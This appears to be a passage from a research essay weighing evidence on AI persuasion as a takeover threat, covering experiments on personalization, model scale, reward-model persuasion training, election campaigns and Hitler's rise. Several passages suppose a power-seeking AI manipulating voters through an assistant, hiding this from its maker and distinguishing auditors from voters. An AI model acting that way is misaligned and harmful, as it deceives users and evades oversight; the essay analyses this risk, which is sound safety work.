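Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. The simulation of personality-matched advertisements compares a good match with a poor one. A campaign would compare tailoring with its best generic message, which is a harder test. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly tailored messages were 1.7 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones and 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic message. Neither difference was statistically significant, but researchers who each made only one of these comparisons could easily get opposite impressions of whether tailoring helps.

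GPT-4's success in debates is similarly hard to interpret. When an AI that knows its listener's age and party out-persuades a human, the personal facts may have helped, or the AI may simply be a better debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows that AI can now beat expert persuaders anyway, so a win over a human is poor evidence about whether personalization helps.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured, since people may like a message that suits them without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for donations to charity. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave.

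Researchers have matched messages to people in two different ways. Tappin and colleagues used the measured responses of thousands of people, whereas GPT-4 guessed from a description. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford gives a reason to distrust guesses. Campaign staff tend to assume that what appeals to them will appeal to swing voters, who are usually older and less political. A language model might make the same kind of mistake.

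When researchers have data on how people respond to messages, targeting on more traits can sometimes help. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how well different messages would get people to choose efficient light bulbs. On its index of energy use, where lower is better, the best single message scored 1.88 and messages chosen using twenty traits scored 1.84. Targeting with ten traits improved the index by only 0.01. Choosing a light bulb is very different from changing a political conviction, but the result shows that one trait isn't always enough.

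### Seventy-seven thousand conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion so far, tested personalization alongside other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults and ran between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 political positions.

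Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion about 3 points (41 to 52 percent) further than fixed 200-word messages by the same models. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Argyle and colleagues had found no advantage for conversation over fixed messages, perhaps because their conversations were shorter, lasting a few minutes at most.

The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its knowledge of the listener. The table shows the persuasive effect before each change and how much the change added.

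| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training, predicted from the trend | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be of the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training for open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

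"Persuasion training" in the table means reward modelling. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. A second method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, had no clear effect.

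Reward modelling raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many small models can run on a laptop. An AI seeking power, or a person using one, would therefore not need a large data centre for each persuader, which makes it easier to reach many people at once.

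The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, rather than to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or ask at length about the listener's views before arguing. The last two instructions did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Both tailor the conversation to the listener, so their poor results are further evidence against personalization, at least as these models carried it out.

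### How much did knowing the listener add?

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalization. In the first experiment, some models received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Later, the researchers trained models on conversations that included this information and nine more details, such as age, political party and trust in AI. They also gave all of this information to the reward model used to choose the replies.

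Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point. The experiment was large enough to show that personalization helps, but the gain is only about 5 percent of the persuasive effect without it. A gain this small also explains why smaller experiments kept finding no benefit. Argyle and colleagues, for example, could not have detected an advantage of 0.4 points.

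Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. That is a reasonable reading, but every conversation in the study was personalized to some extent, because a chatbot with no information about a listener can still ask questions and answer objections. The 0.43 points measure only the added effect of giving the model information about the listener in advance.

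Conversation was about 3 points more persuasive than a fixed message, which gives a rough idea of how much adapting to a listener might help. That difference includes everything the AI gained by responding to what people wrote, but conversations also contain more facts and last longer, which probably explains much of it. Even if adapting accounted for all 3 points, it would not turn a modest effect into an enormous one in nine minutes.

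### Larger models

Model size would matter a great deal to an AI takeover if persuasion improved with size as quickly as some other abilities have. Many of the same researchers had tested whether larger models write more persuasive single messages in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024). They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policies and showed them to 25,982 people. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points.

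The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Each doubling of size added about 0.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters would therefore add as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, although the second step costs far more.

This rule may overstate how persuasive the largest models are. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best commercial systems in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues think larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote clear English, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores on these tasks, so a bigger model could not do better on them. Bocconi University's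 account of the version published in 2025 says that a model ten times larger than the leading ones might gain less than 1 point.

Persuasion seems to have more room to improve in conversation than in short messages, because a long conversation lets a model use more facts than fit in 200 words. Across all the models in the conversation study, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.13. But among the models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Grok 3, probably the largest, moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

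If the overall trend continued, doubling an effect of 10.6 points through model size alone would take about 6.7 tenfold increases in computing power (10.6/1.59), or nearly five million times as much. This extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it shows how slowly persuasion would grow if only model size changed.

Training methods also affect how persuasive a model is. The two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart, apparently differed only in what OpenAI did after the initial training. Yet their effects differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 that the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Gains from training are hard to forecast, because companies don't publish their methods and a new method could have a larger effect than any so far. In the 2026 contest with champion debaters, newer models moved British listeners by about 13 points, not much more than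 the best model did in early 2025. This is only a weak check on recent progress, because the positions and the length of the conversations differed.

### All the levers together

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the best available combination of model, training, instructions and personalization would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who had disagreed with the position beforehand, the estimate was 26.1 points. Both figures are less than twice the corresponding average, so all the methods known in 2025 together did not make AI's effect larger than the range for ordinary persuasion.

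The AI was less accurate when it was more persuasive. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average conversation.

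The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of good ones. Someone using AI to persuade people therefore has little reason to ask it to lie, or to stop it from lying unless somebody checks the claims.

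### Months of conversation with one person

All these results come from single conversations or messages. An AI companion or assistant that someone uses every day could learn far more about them than their age, party and a paragraph of opinion. It could remember what they said when they were lonely or angry, and notice which arguments they later repeated as their own. Argyle and colleagues note that their experiments did not cover repeated contact or background information that is hard to obtain.

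In work from 2026, researchers have begun to build such systems but have hardly measured their effects on people. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuader that remembers past sessions, including which strategies have worked on a user and which concessions the user tends to make. The paper reports that the persuader produced responses suited to the individual when tested on a dataset of interactions spanning several years, but this doesn't show that those responses would change a real person's mind.

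*Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to judge how persuasive other models are. Models given a listener's full profile scored much higher, and the stronger models kept improving over six turns while weaker ones levelled off. Most experiments with people have found less benefit from personalization. The judging model may simply favour messages that look personal, much as campaign staff do.

Experiments with human listeners are still short. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested AI persuaders on 171 people in conversations of at most ten turns. Of these people, 24 talked aloud with the AI and changed their views more than a control group did, which is some evidence about spoken persuasion, but from a very small sample. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment that lasted for months.

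Knowing someone intimately may also not help much in persuading them. The essayist who ranked the levels of persuasion suspects that people do not differ much in what motivates them, and that tailoring appeals to each individual would add little beyond using about a hundred profiles. Religions and advertisers already adapt their appeals to different audiences. Seven yes-or-no facts about a person are enough to define 128 profiles, and in most of the political experiments, using a second fact added nothing to using one.

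These profiles may contain the wrong facts. A recent bereavement or a quarrel with a brother might be a better guide than age or party to which argument will move a person. A friend who knows such things can also choose the right moment to speak, which an experiment with a single conversation can't test. Barnes expects companion bots to earn trust, which could also give an AI influence without a better argument. Despite these doubts, the essayist guesses that mass persuasion fitted to each individual is possible and "could be quite scary".

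An AI could also experiment on one person, trying different approaches and keeping those that work. Rand points out that sellers can do this easily because they see who buys, whereas political campaigns rarely learn whose mind they changed. An AI companion that someone used daily would get constant feedback, but it would be noisy, because people's opinions and moods vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the AI.

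Suppose the AI compares two approaches on one person, whose answers vary between conversations with a standard deviation of σ points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d points, it needs about 16 × (σ/d)² conversations with each approach. If σ is 10 and d is 2, it needs 400 conversations with each, which would take more than two years at one conversation a day. If d is 10 instead, it needs only 16 with each, which would take about a month.

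Trial and error on one person would therefore be too slow to find small improvements but could quickly find a large weakness, if the person had one. This calculation assumes that each conversation starts fresh, but a real person would remember earlier attempts and might grow suspicious. An AI with millions of users could find small improvements much faster by combining what it learned from all of them. It would then be learning what works on certain kinds of people, and how much more persuasive this could make it depends on how many kinds there are.

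## How much of the effect survives outside paid experiments?

Paid experiments supply an AI with attentive listeners. In ordinary life it would have to find people and hold their interest first. Afterwards they would go back to their usual news and friends. The effect on a society is roughly:

lasting change = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts − what opponents undo

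Suppose an AI contacts everyone in an electorate of one million, and 10 percent have a conversation with it. If it persuades 12.9 percent of those 100,000 people, it initially gains 12,900 supporters. If only 1.9 percent of the 100,000 stay persuaded, it keeps 1,900, or about one in 500 voters.

The two rates come from the AI's immediate and later effects in the contest with champion debaters. Those effects were measured in points on an attitude scale, not as shares of people changing sides, so the example illustrates the proportions and is not a forecast of votes. It also leaves out opponents. A rival AI with equal reach and skill could cancel the gain, as evenly matched campaigns cancel each other out.

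Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the gain, but some factors can grow much more than others. An effect of 12.9 percent can rise less than eightfold before it reaches 100 percent. The share of people who talk to the AI could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent of the country, a 500-fold range.

### Audience size and persuasive skill

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a similar argument about online content in general. The most widely seen items often reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical ones, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

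In Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaign advertisements, an advertisement two standard deviations above the average was only about twice as persuasive as the average one. A campaign could get the same gain by showing an average advertisement to twice as many people. AI's advantage over the coached debaters, about 1.4 to 1, is also small compared with the differences in reach between sources.

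The argument is based on the messages people make now, so it can't rule out a superpersuader. A large audience may also consist mostly of people who already agree, as it did for the Russian accounts on Twitter. Still, the argument suggests that an AI of roughly human ability would gain more from finding listeners than from improving its messages.

### What it costs to start a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of finding listeners. They found that an older version of Claude did about as well as human campaign videos. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

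The researchers then recruited people to chat through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without an offer of $1 for a conversation. They also calculated the cost of paying people on Prolific, a website for survey participants, and compared all three methods with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Lasting effect assumed (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
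|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat after an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat after a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video, but this depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in ordinary life and the video only 1 percent. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect a video would keep. The median answer was 14 percent, and the lowest was 1 percent.

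If a video has a lasting effect of 5 points and costs 5 cents a view, persuading one person costs $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. That is $100 if 1 percent survives and about $7 if 14 percent does. The video is cheaper than every chatbot method if more than about 2 percent of its effect survives.

The low assumption may be closer to the truth than the experts' median, since Sides and colleagues estimated that each vote cost more than $100 in races for both governor and president. But those were votes for candidates, while the people in the table only came to support a tuition policy.

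The chatbot's figures are probably too favourable. Chen and colleagues found that people on Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta did. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem neutral.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot at all was a bigger obstacle than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation had an effect of 5 points, 100 times the 0.05 points for a view of the YouTube video. But averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement, the effect would be 0.044 points, slightly less than that of the video.

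At the same response rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 people. Talking to every active American user of Prolific would persuade about 5,500. Newer chatbots have raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points instead of 13. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per person persuaded would fall by about a third, but the number of people who answer the advertisement would stay the same.

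### Fading and repetition

How fast persuasion fades depends partly on what researchers measure. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 40 percent of the chatbot's effect on support for the tuition policy remained after five weeks, compared with 57 percent of its effect on a broader index of three questions about immigrants and public benefits.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested how long the effects of partisan news last. In the first of its three experiments, people read a Fox News article against legalizing marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour of it, or an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.22 two weeks later. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect grew, and participants had chosen another article to read in between. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any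 point.

The other two experiments concerned breaking up large technology companies. People who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up 0.49 more of the nine listed companies than people who watched a cooking video, and about half of that difference remained a week later. A Fox clip reduced the number by 0.31 at first, but after a week the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of a Fox article had almost vanished by then. The effect of a few minutes of news can therefore last a week, but often doesn't.

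Whether the effects of repeated messages add up matters more for an AI that could talk to someone every day. Suppose conversations take place five weeks apart, each adds 13 points of support, and 5/13 of the accumulated gain remains by the next one. The gain is 13 points after the first conversation, 18 after the second and 20 after the third, and it levels off at 13/(1 − 5/13), or about 21 points, falling to about 8 before each new conversation. If a second conversation only restores what has faded, the gain never exceeds 13 points. More frequent conversations would leave less time for fading, but the arguments might also persuade less when repeated.

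Baum and colleagues tried to measure whether repeated exposure increases the effect by giving some participants two partisan articles, a week apart. They found no reliable sign that two articles had more effect than one. But they divided 1,194 people among nine combinations of articles, which left at most 148 in each. For Fox, two articles could have had anything from 5.9 times the effect of one to 4.6 times that effect in the opposite direction. They calculate that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of people.

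Earlier studies disagree about whether repeating a message adds to its effect. One experiment found that a second partisan message added something, though less than the first, while others found that repetition added nothing. People tend to believe claims they have heard before, but Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI and elections, point out that this depends on whether they trust the source. Repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

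In the largest field test of repetition, Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. This is strong evidence that repeated advertisements don't add up to mass persuasion, but weaker evidence about conversations, in which an AI could bring up something new each time and answer the objections a person raised the day before.

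### The elections of 2024

Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2024 and concluded that AI had far smaller effects than feared. Some commentators had warned that it would flood countries with convincing falsehoods and decide who won. In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta reported that AI had produced less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the year's elections.

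Simon and Altay think the main bottleneck is attention. The internet already contained more false stories than anyone could read, and most people got their news from a few familiar sources, so propagandists gained little by producing more falsehoods. Politicians and other famous people had much larger audiences. Even when a fake did spread, as an audio clip did two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, nobody could show that it changed the result.

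Most of this evidence concerns fake pictures, recordings and posts that somebody noticed. It is weak evidence about persuasive conversation, which campaigns hardly used in 2024. Simon and Altay accept that better data are needed and that subtle effects could have gone undetected. Their argument against a large effect is more convincing, because polls would probably have shown a mass change of opinion.

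### The midterms of 2026

Campaigns used AI much more in the American midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Some contained invented scenes, such as a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. Voters still encountered these as advertisements, so there is little reason to expect them to have much larger effects than other advertisements.

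Some campaigns also used AI to hold conversations by text message. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate used a virtual assistant to text more than 1.1 million people whom the group considered undecided. A little over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The liberal candidate won easily, but nobody has shown that the texts contributed. The assistant used only the group's material, so it may have been less capable than the chatbots in the experiments.

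NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports similar figures from Vector Political, a company that runs such conversations for campaigns. The table compares these figures with the response to the paid Meta advertisement.

| Invitation | Number sent or seen | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 conversations | 0.9% |
| Texts in Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replies | 0.9% |
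| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |

A partner at Vector Political also told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. That would mean long conversations with 0.5 to 2 percent of the people contacted, which is consistent with the table. The counts come from organizations that sell or promote the method, and a reply may be only a request to stop. On these figures, an AI that depends on such invitations might hold a conversation with 1 percent of an electorate rather than the 10 percent in the example. It would gain 1,290 people at first and keep 190 of them.

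Texting may be an especially poor way to reach people. One woman in Ohio told NPR that she gets up to five political messages a day and can't tell who sends them. Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democrats with technology, argued that campaigns shouldn't use AI to "rescue channels that people already hate".

No one seems to have published a measurement of AI's effect on the midterm vote yet. Two weeks after the election, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that basic questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open. Vendors say their clients prefer to keep methods private.

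This lack of reported effects is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because an ordinary experiment would probably miss one. Suppose 1 percent of the people who receive a text talk to the AI, and the conversation raises support by 5 percentage points. The average effect across everyone who received the text is then 0.05 points. In an evenly divided electorate, a researcher would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

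It would be far more efficient to randomize only the people who reply, as Kalla and Broockman did with voters who came to the door. The AI would discuss something unrelated with half of those who replied. If 10,000 people replied and all of them answered a later survey, researchers could detect an effect of about 3 points. A single statewide campaign could therefore produce useful evidence if it shared the results.

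### Voters who ask the AI

Sceptics can reasonably say that the response to these invitations shows how little people want to discuss politics with a machine. But more than a billion people already use AI by choice, and an AI doesn't need to advertise to reach people who already consult it.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them. Xinhua reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary of search results. If one in five voters did ask a chatbot about a race, that would be about 20 times the share who respond to a campaign's AI texts.

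The actual number of political questions may be much lower. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study for a public relations firm that estimated people ask chatbots about 650,000 political questions each week. If each question came from a different American adult, that would be about one adult in 400. People may have asked more often as the election approached, and surveys often overstate what people will do, so the share for the midterms is uncertain.

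Talking to an AI about politics is also different from talking to an AI that is trying to persuade the user. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views, then compared the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that chatbots may select facts that support what people already think, leaving them more confident but no better informed.

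The researchers in the NOTUS article found that chatbots would not endorse candidates, but *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some recommended candidates. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48 percent of the time. Such errors could make people lose their vote, but they aren't persuasion unless they mostly favour one side.

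Other people have tried to get their message across through the assistants. The study in the NOTUS article found that chatbots often cited Democratic senator Jon Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled, and it recommended that other campaigns write for chatbots. Propagandists can also spread falsehoods through chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a fake, Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories.

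### If the assistant is the persuader

An assistant trying to change votes would have a large advantage in reach. If 20 percent of the million voters in the example asked it about the election, and it moved 12.9 percent of them, it would gain 25,800 people at first, compared with 1,290 for an AI that texted everyone. Even if its conversations were only a tenth as effective, it would gain twice as many people as the texting AI. The fading of the effect over time would also matter less, because many people would ask in the last days before they voted.

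People would often ask chatbots about the races where persuasion works best. Voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor offices that get little news coverage, and Sides and colleagues found that television advertising has its largest effects in that kind of race. Opponents would also struggle to answer arguments they couldn't hear, though they could still make their own case in public, and voters could consult a different assistant.

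The need for secrecy would limit how strongly the assistant could try to persuade people. Simon and Altay argue that people would notice all but the subtlest manipulation, and that the manipulation would provoke a backlash from the public and regulators. They are discussing companies that manipulate their own assistants, but an AI acting on its own would face the same risk and would also have to hide the manipulation from its maker. Anyone can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times and check whether the answers favor one side. An assistant that only left out inconvenient facts would be harder to catch, especially if it could tell auditors from voters.

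Trust is another limit. Only 1 percent of the people in the consultants' survey called AI their most credible source on the election. A companion bot like the one Barnes describes might earn far more trust, but Simon and Altay point out that there is little evidence that even spouses change each other's politics much. Couples mostly agree from the start, and any later convergence may come from sharing an income and a home.

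That is a good reason not to assume that closeness brings political influence, though couples who already agree have little to persuade each other of. An AI companion would talk to people of every opinion, but if it often argued against their politics, many might switch to an assistant that agreed with them.

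## How did the most successful demagogues win power?

People who expect superpersuasion often point to leaders of mass movements, and none of the experiments described so far included such a leader. The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who normally dislike cults. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, replied that Hubbard was nowhere near the limit, and that people stop calling someone a "cult leader" when he does much better than Hubbard did.

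Alexander ranked Hitler above Hubbard because Hitler rose from nothing to rule one of the world's great powers. He ranked Muhammad higher still, as a merchant who began by converting his family and died as the ruler of Arabia. "The level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about," he wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange in his newsletter *AI #92*, added that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then think for as long as it needed before each sentence and rehearse the conversation on simulated listeners.

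Alexander also argued that anyone who thinks the best persuader so far marks the limit has to give a reason. Socrates might have assumed that the world gets no colder than Athens in winter, but finding the real lower limit of temperature took careful experiments and a theory. Alexander is right that the best persuader so far doesn't necessarily mark the limit, but his comparison treats Hitler's career as a measure of persuasive skill. If Hitler owed most of his rise to unemployment, allies and luck, his career is weaker evidence of how far persuasion can go, and a better persuader might gain little without the same help.

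### Checking Alexander's examples

Alexander's claim that the Nazi party had 55 members when Hitler joined is about right. Hitler joined its predecessor in Munich in 1919 and received membership number 555, but the party had started counting at 501 to look bigger. He became chancellor more than thirteen years later, not the "about ten years" Alexander gives. In between, he led a failed coup, went to prison, and saw his party win less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928.

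The claim that historians put Hitler's approval at 90 percent while he was killing millions and fighting on two fronts is weak. Nobody ran free opinion polls in Nazi Germany, and elections under the dictatorship didn't measure real support. The historian Ian Kershaw, who studied the regime's secret reports on public mood, placed the peak of Hitler's popularity around the defeat of France in 1940, before most of the killing. Even a reliable figure of 90 percent wouldn't show how Hitler won power, because by then he controlled the schools and the press.

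Alexander also credits Hitler's rise entirely to social skill, which leaves out a private army, street violence, money from industrialists and the politicians who put him in office. Alexander dismisses the circumstances, arguing that racism and discontent exist everywhere but there has been only one Hitler. But we would also expect such a rise to be rare if it needs several unlikely things to happen together. And Hitler was less unusual than this suggests, since Mussolini had become prime minister of Italy in 1922, also by appointment and without a majority.

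Muhammad's career is harder to use as evidence. Alexander's outline follows the traditional account, but nobody can measure how much of early Islam's growth came from preaching and how much from alliances and victories in battle. Much of the achievement Alexander describes consists of conquests outside Arabia, which Muhammad's successors made after his death. Hitler's career is a better test because Germany published detailed election results for every county.

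### From 3 percent to 44 percent

The table shows the Nazi share of the vote in five parliamentary elections.

| Election | Nazi vote (%) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6 | Before the Depression |
| September 1930 | 18.3 | Depression under way, after a campaign against Germany's war reparations |
| July 1932 | 37.3 | Nearly 6 million unemployed |
| November 1932 | 33.1 | Nazis still out of government |
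| March 1933 | 43.9 | Hitler chancellor, Communist leaders under arrest |

Hitler led the Nazi party throughout the period from 1928 to 1932, and he had been a practised speaker since the early 1920s. The biggest change in those years was in the economy. Incomes and foreign trade collapsed, and unemployment reached about 25 percent. The unemployed seldom voted for the Nazis. Support came more often from small business owners and salaried employees who feared they would be ruined next.

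Economic misery alone doesn't explain why these voters chose the Nazis over other parties. It could have created an audience that only a great speaker could win. If so, the party should have gained more where Hitler spoke.

### What Hitler's speeches added

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this. In 1925, many German states banned Hitler from speaking in public. He made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban, and the election of March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people again each time they came.

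Hitler's party chose where he spoke, so simply comparing places he visited with places he didn't would mislead. He tended to visit populous counties where a few votes could win or lose a seat and, from 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties was to get a visit. They then matched counties within 10 kilometres of a speech with similar ones farther away and compared how the vote changed in the two groups.

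In the parliamentary elections, most estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi Party doubled its vote, it gained about 2 points less in the counties near his speeches than in the matched counties. The effect was no larger in places with several visits or bigger crowds.

Hitler's campaign appearances produced one clear gain, in the presidential election of 1932. Paul von Hindenburg, the elderly incumbent, led Hitler by 49.6 to 30.1 percent in the first round, then cut the runoff campaign to six days by decree. Hitler hired an aeroplane and made 21 appearances, while Hindenburg made none. Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results* puts the gain at 1 to 2 percentage points in the counties near the venues.

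Those counties had about 4 million eligible voters, judging by their average size, so the speeches would have gained Hitler some 40,000 to 80,000 votes. His total rose by more than 2 million between the two rounds, and he still lost by 16 points. The result fits the American evidence that campaigning works better when the other side is quiet. However, Hindenburg was not entirely silent, because state radio gave campaign airtime only to him.

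These findings are consistent with the stories of people who went to hear Hitler out of curiosity and came away as followers. Suppose 15,000 people, the average crowd, hear a speech in a county with 120,000 eligible voters, and one in twenty switches to the Nazis. The party gains 750 votes, or 0.6 percentage points, too small a gain for Selb and Munzert's method to detect reliably. At the same rate, all the speeches over the six years would have won about 225,000 votes, compared with the nearly 13 million the party gained between May 1928 and July 1932.

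A comparison between counties can't measure Hitler's effect on the party nationwide. People in places he never visited knew his name, and he settled quarrels and set the party's direction for the whole country. Selb and Munzert accept that the speeches may have raised money, attracted members or made the party look energetic, though they found no systematic difference in how fast the local party grew in the years after a visit. Their study is good evidence that his speeches won few votes directly, but it can't show how the party would have done under another leader.

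### Marches and social clubs

Some of the Nazis' other ways of reaching people seem to have worked better. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) studied two Nazi marches through Hamburg in April 1932, with about 13,000 participants in all. They traced the routes from police records and compared election results at 622 polling stations from before and after the marches.

The Nazi vote rose by about 1 percentage point more in areas where every household lived within 200 metres of a march route than in areas where none did (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). The difference remained in March 1933, almost a year later. If everyone along the route saw the march and about a third would have voted Nazi anyway, the march persuaded only about 1.5 percent of the rest. The persistence is unusual, since most effects of modern campaigns fade within weeks.

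Support also spread to neighbourhoods that the marches never reached. Caprettini and colleagues inferred which neighbourhoods had close personal contact from deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic, because neighbourhoods where people died at about the same times had probably been in contact. After the marches, the Nazi vote rose more in neighbourhoods with such links to the route, and this indirect effect made up as much as half of the marches' total effect.

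In areas where the Nazis were weak, the marches gained them nothing and may have lost them votes. We can't learn much about oratory from the study, because most bystanders saw thousands of men marching in step.

Personal contact also mattered for recruiting members. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted the clubs in 229 German towns and cities, including choirs, chess clubs and associations of rabbit breeders. In places with more clubs per person than the median, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined the Nazi party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with 28 in the rest. Existing members used the clubs to spread the party's message and vouch for its officials.

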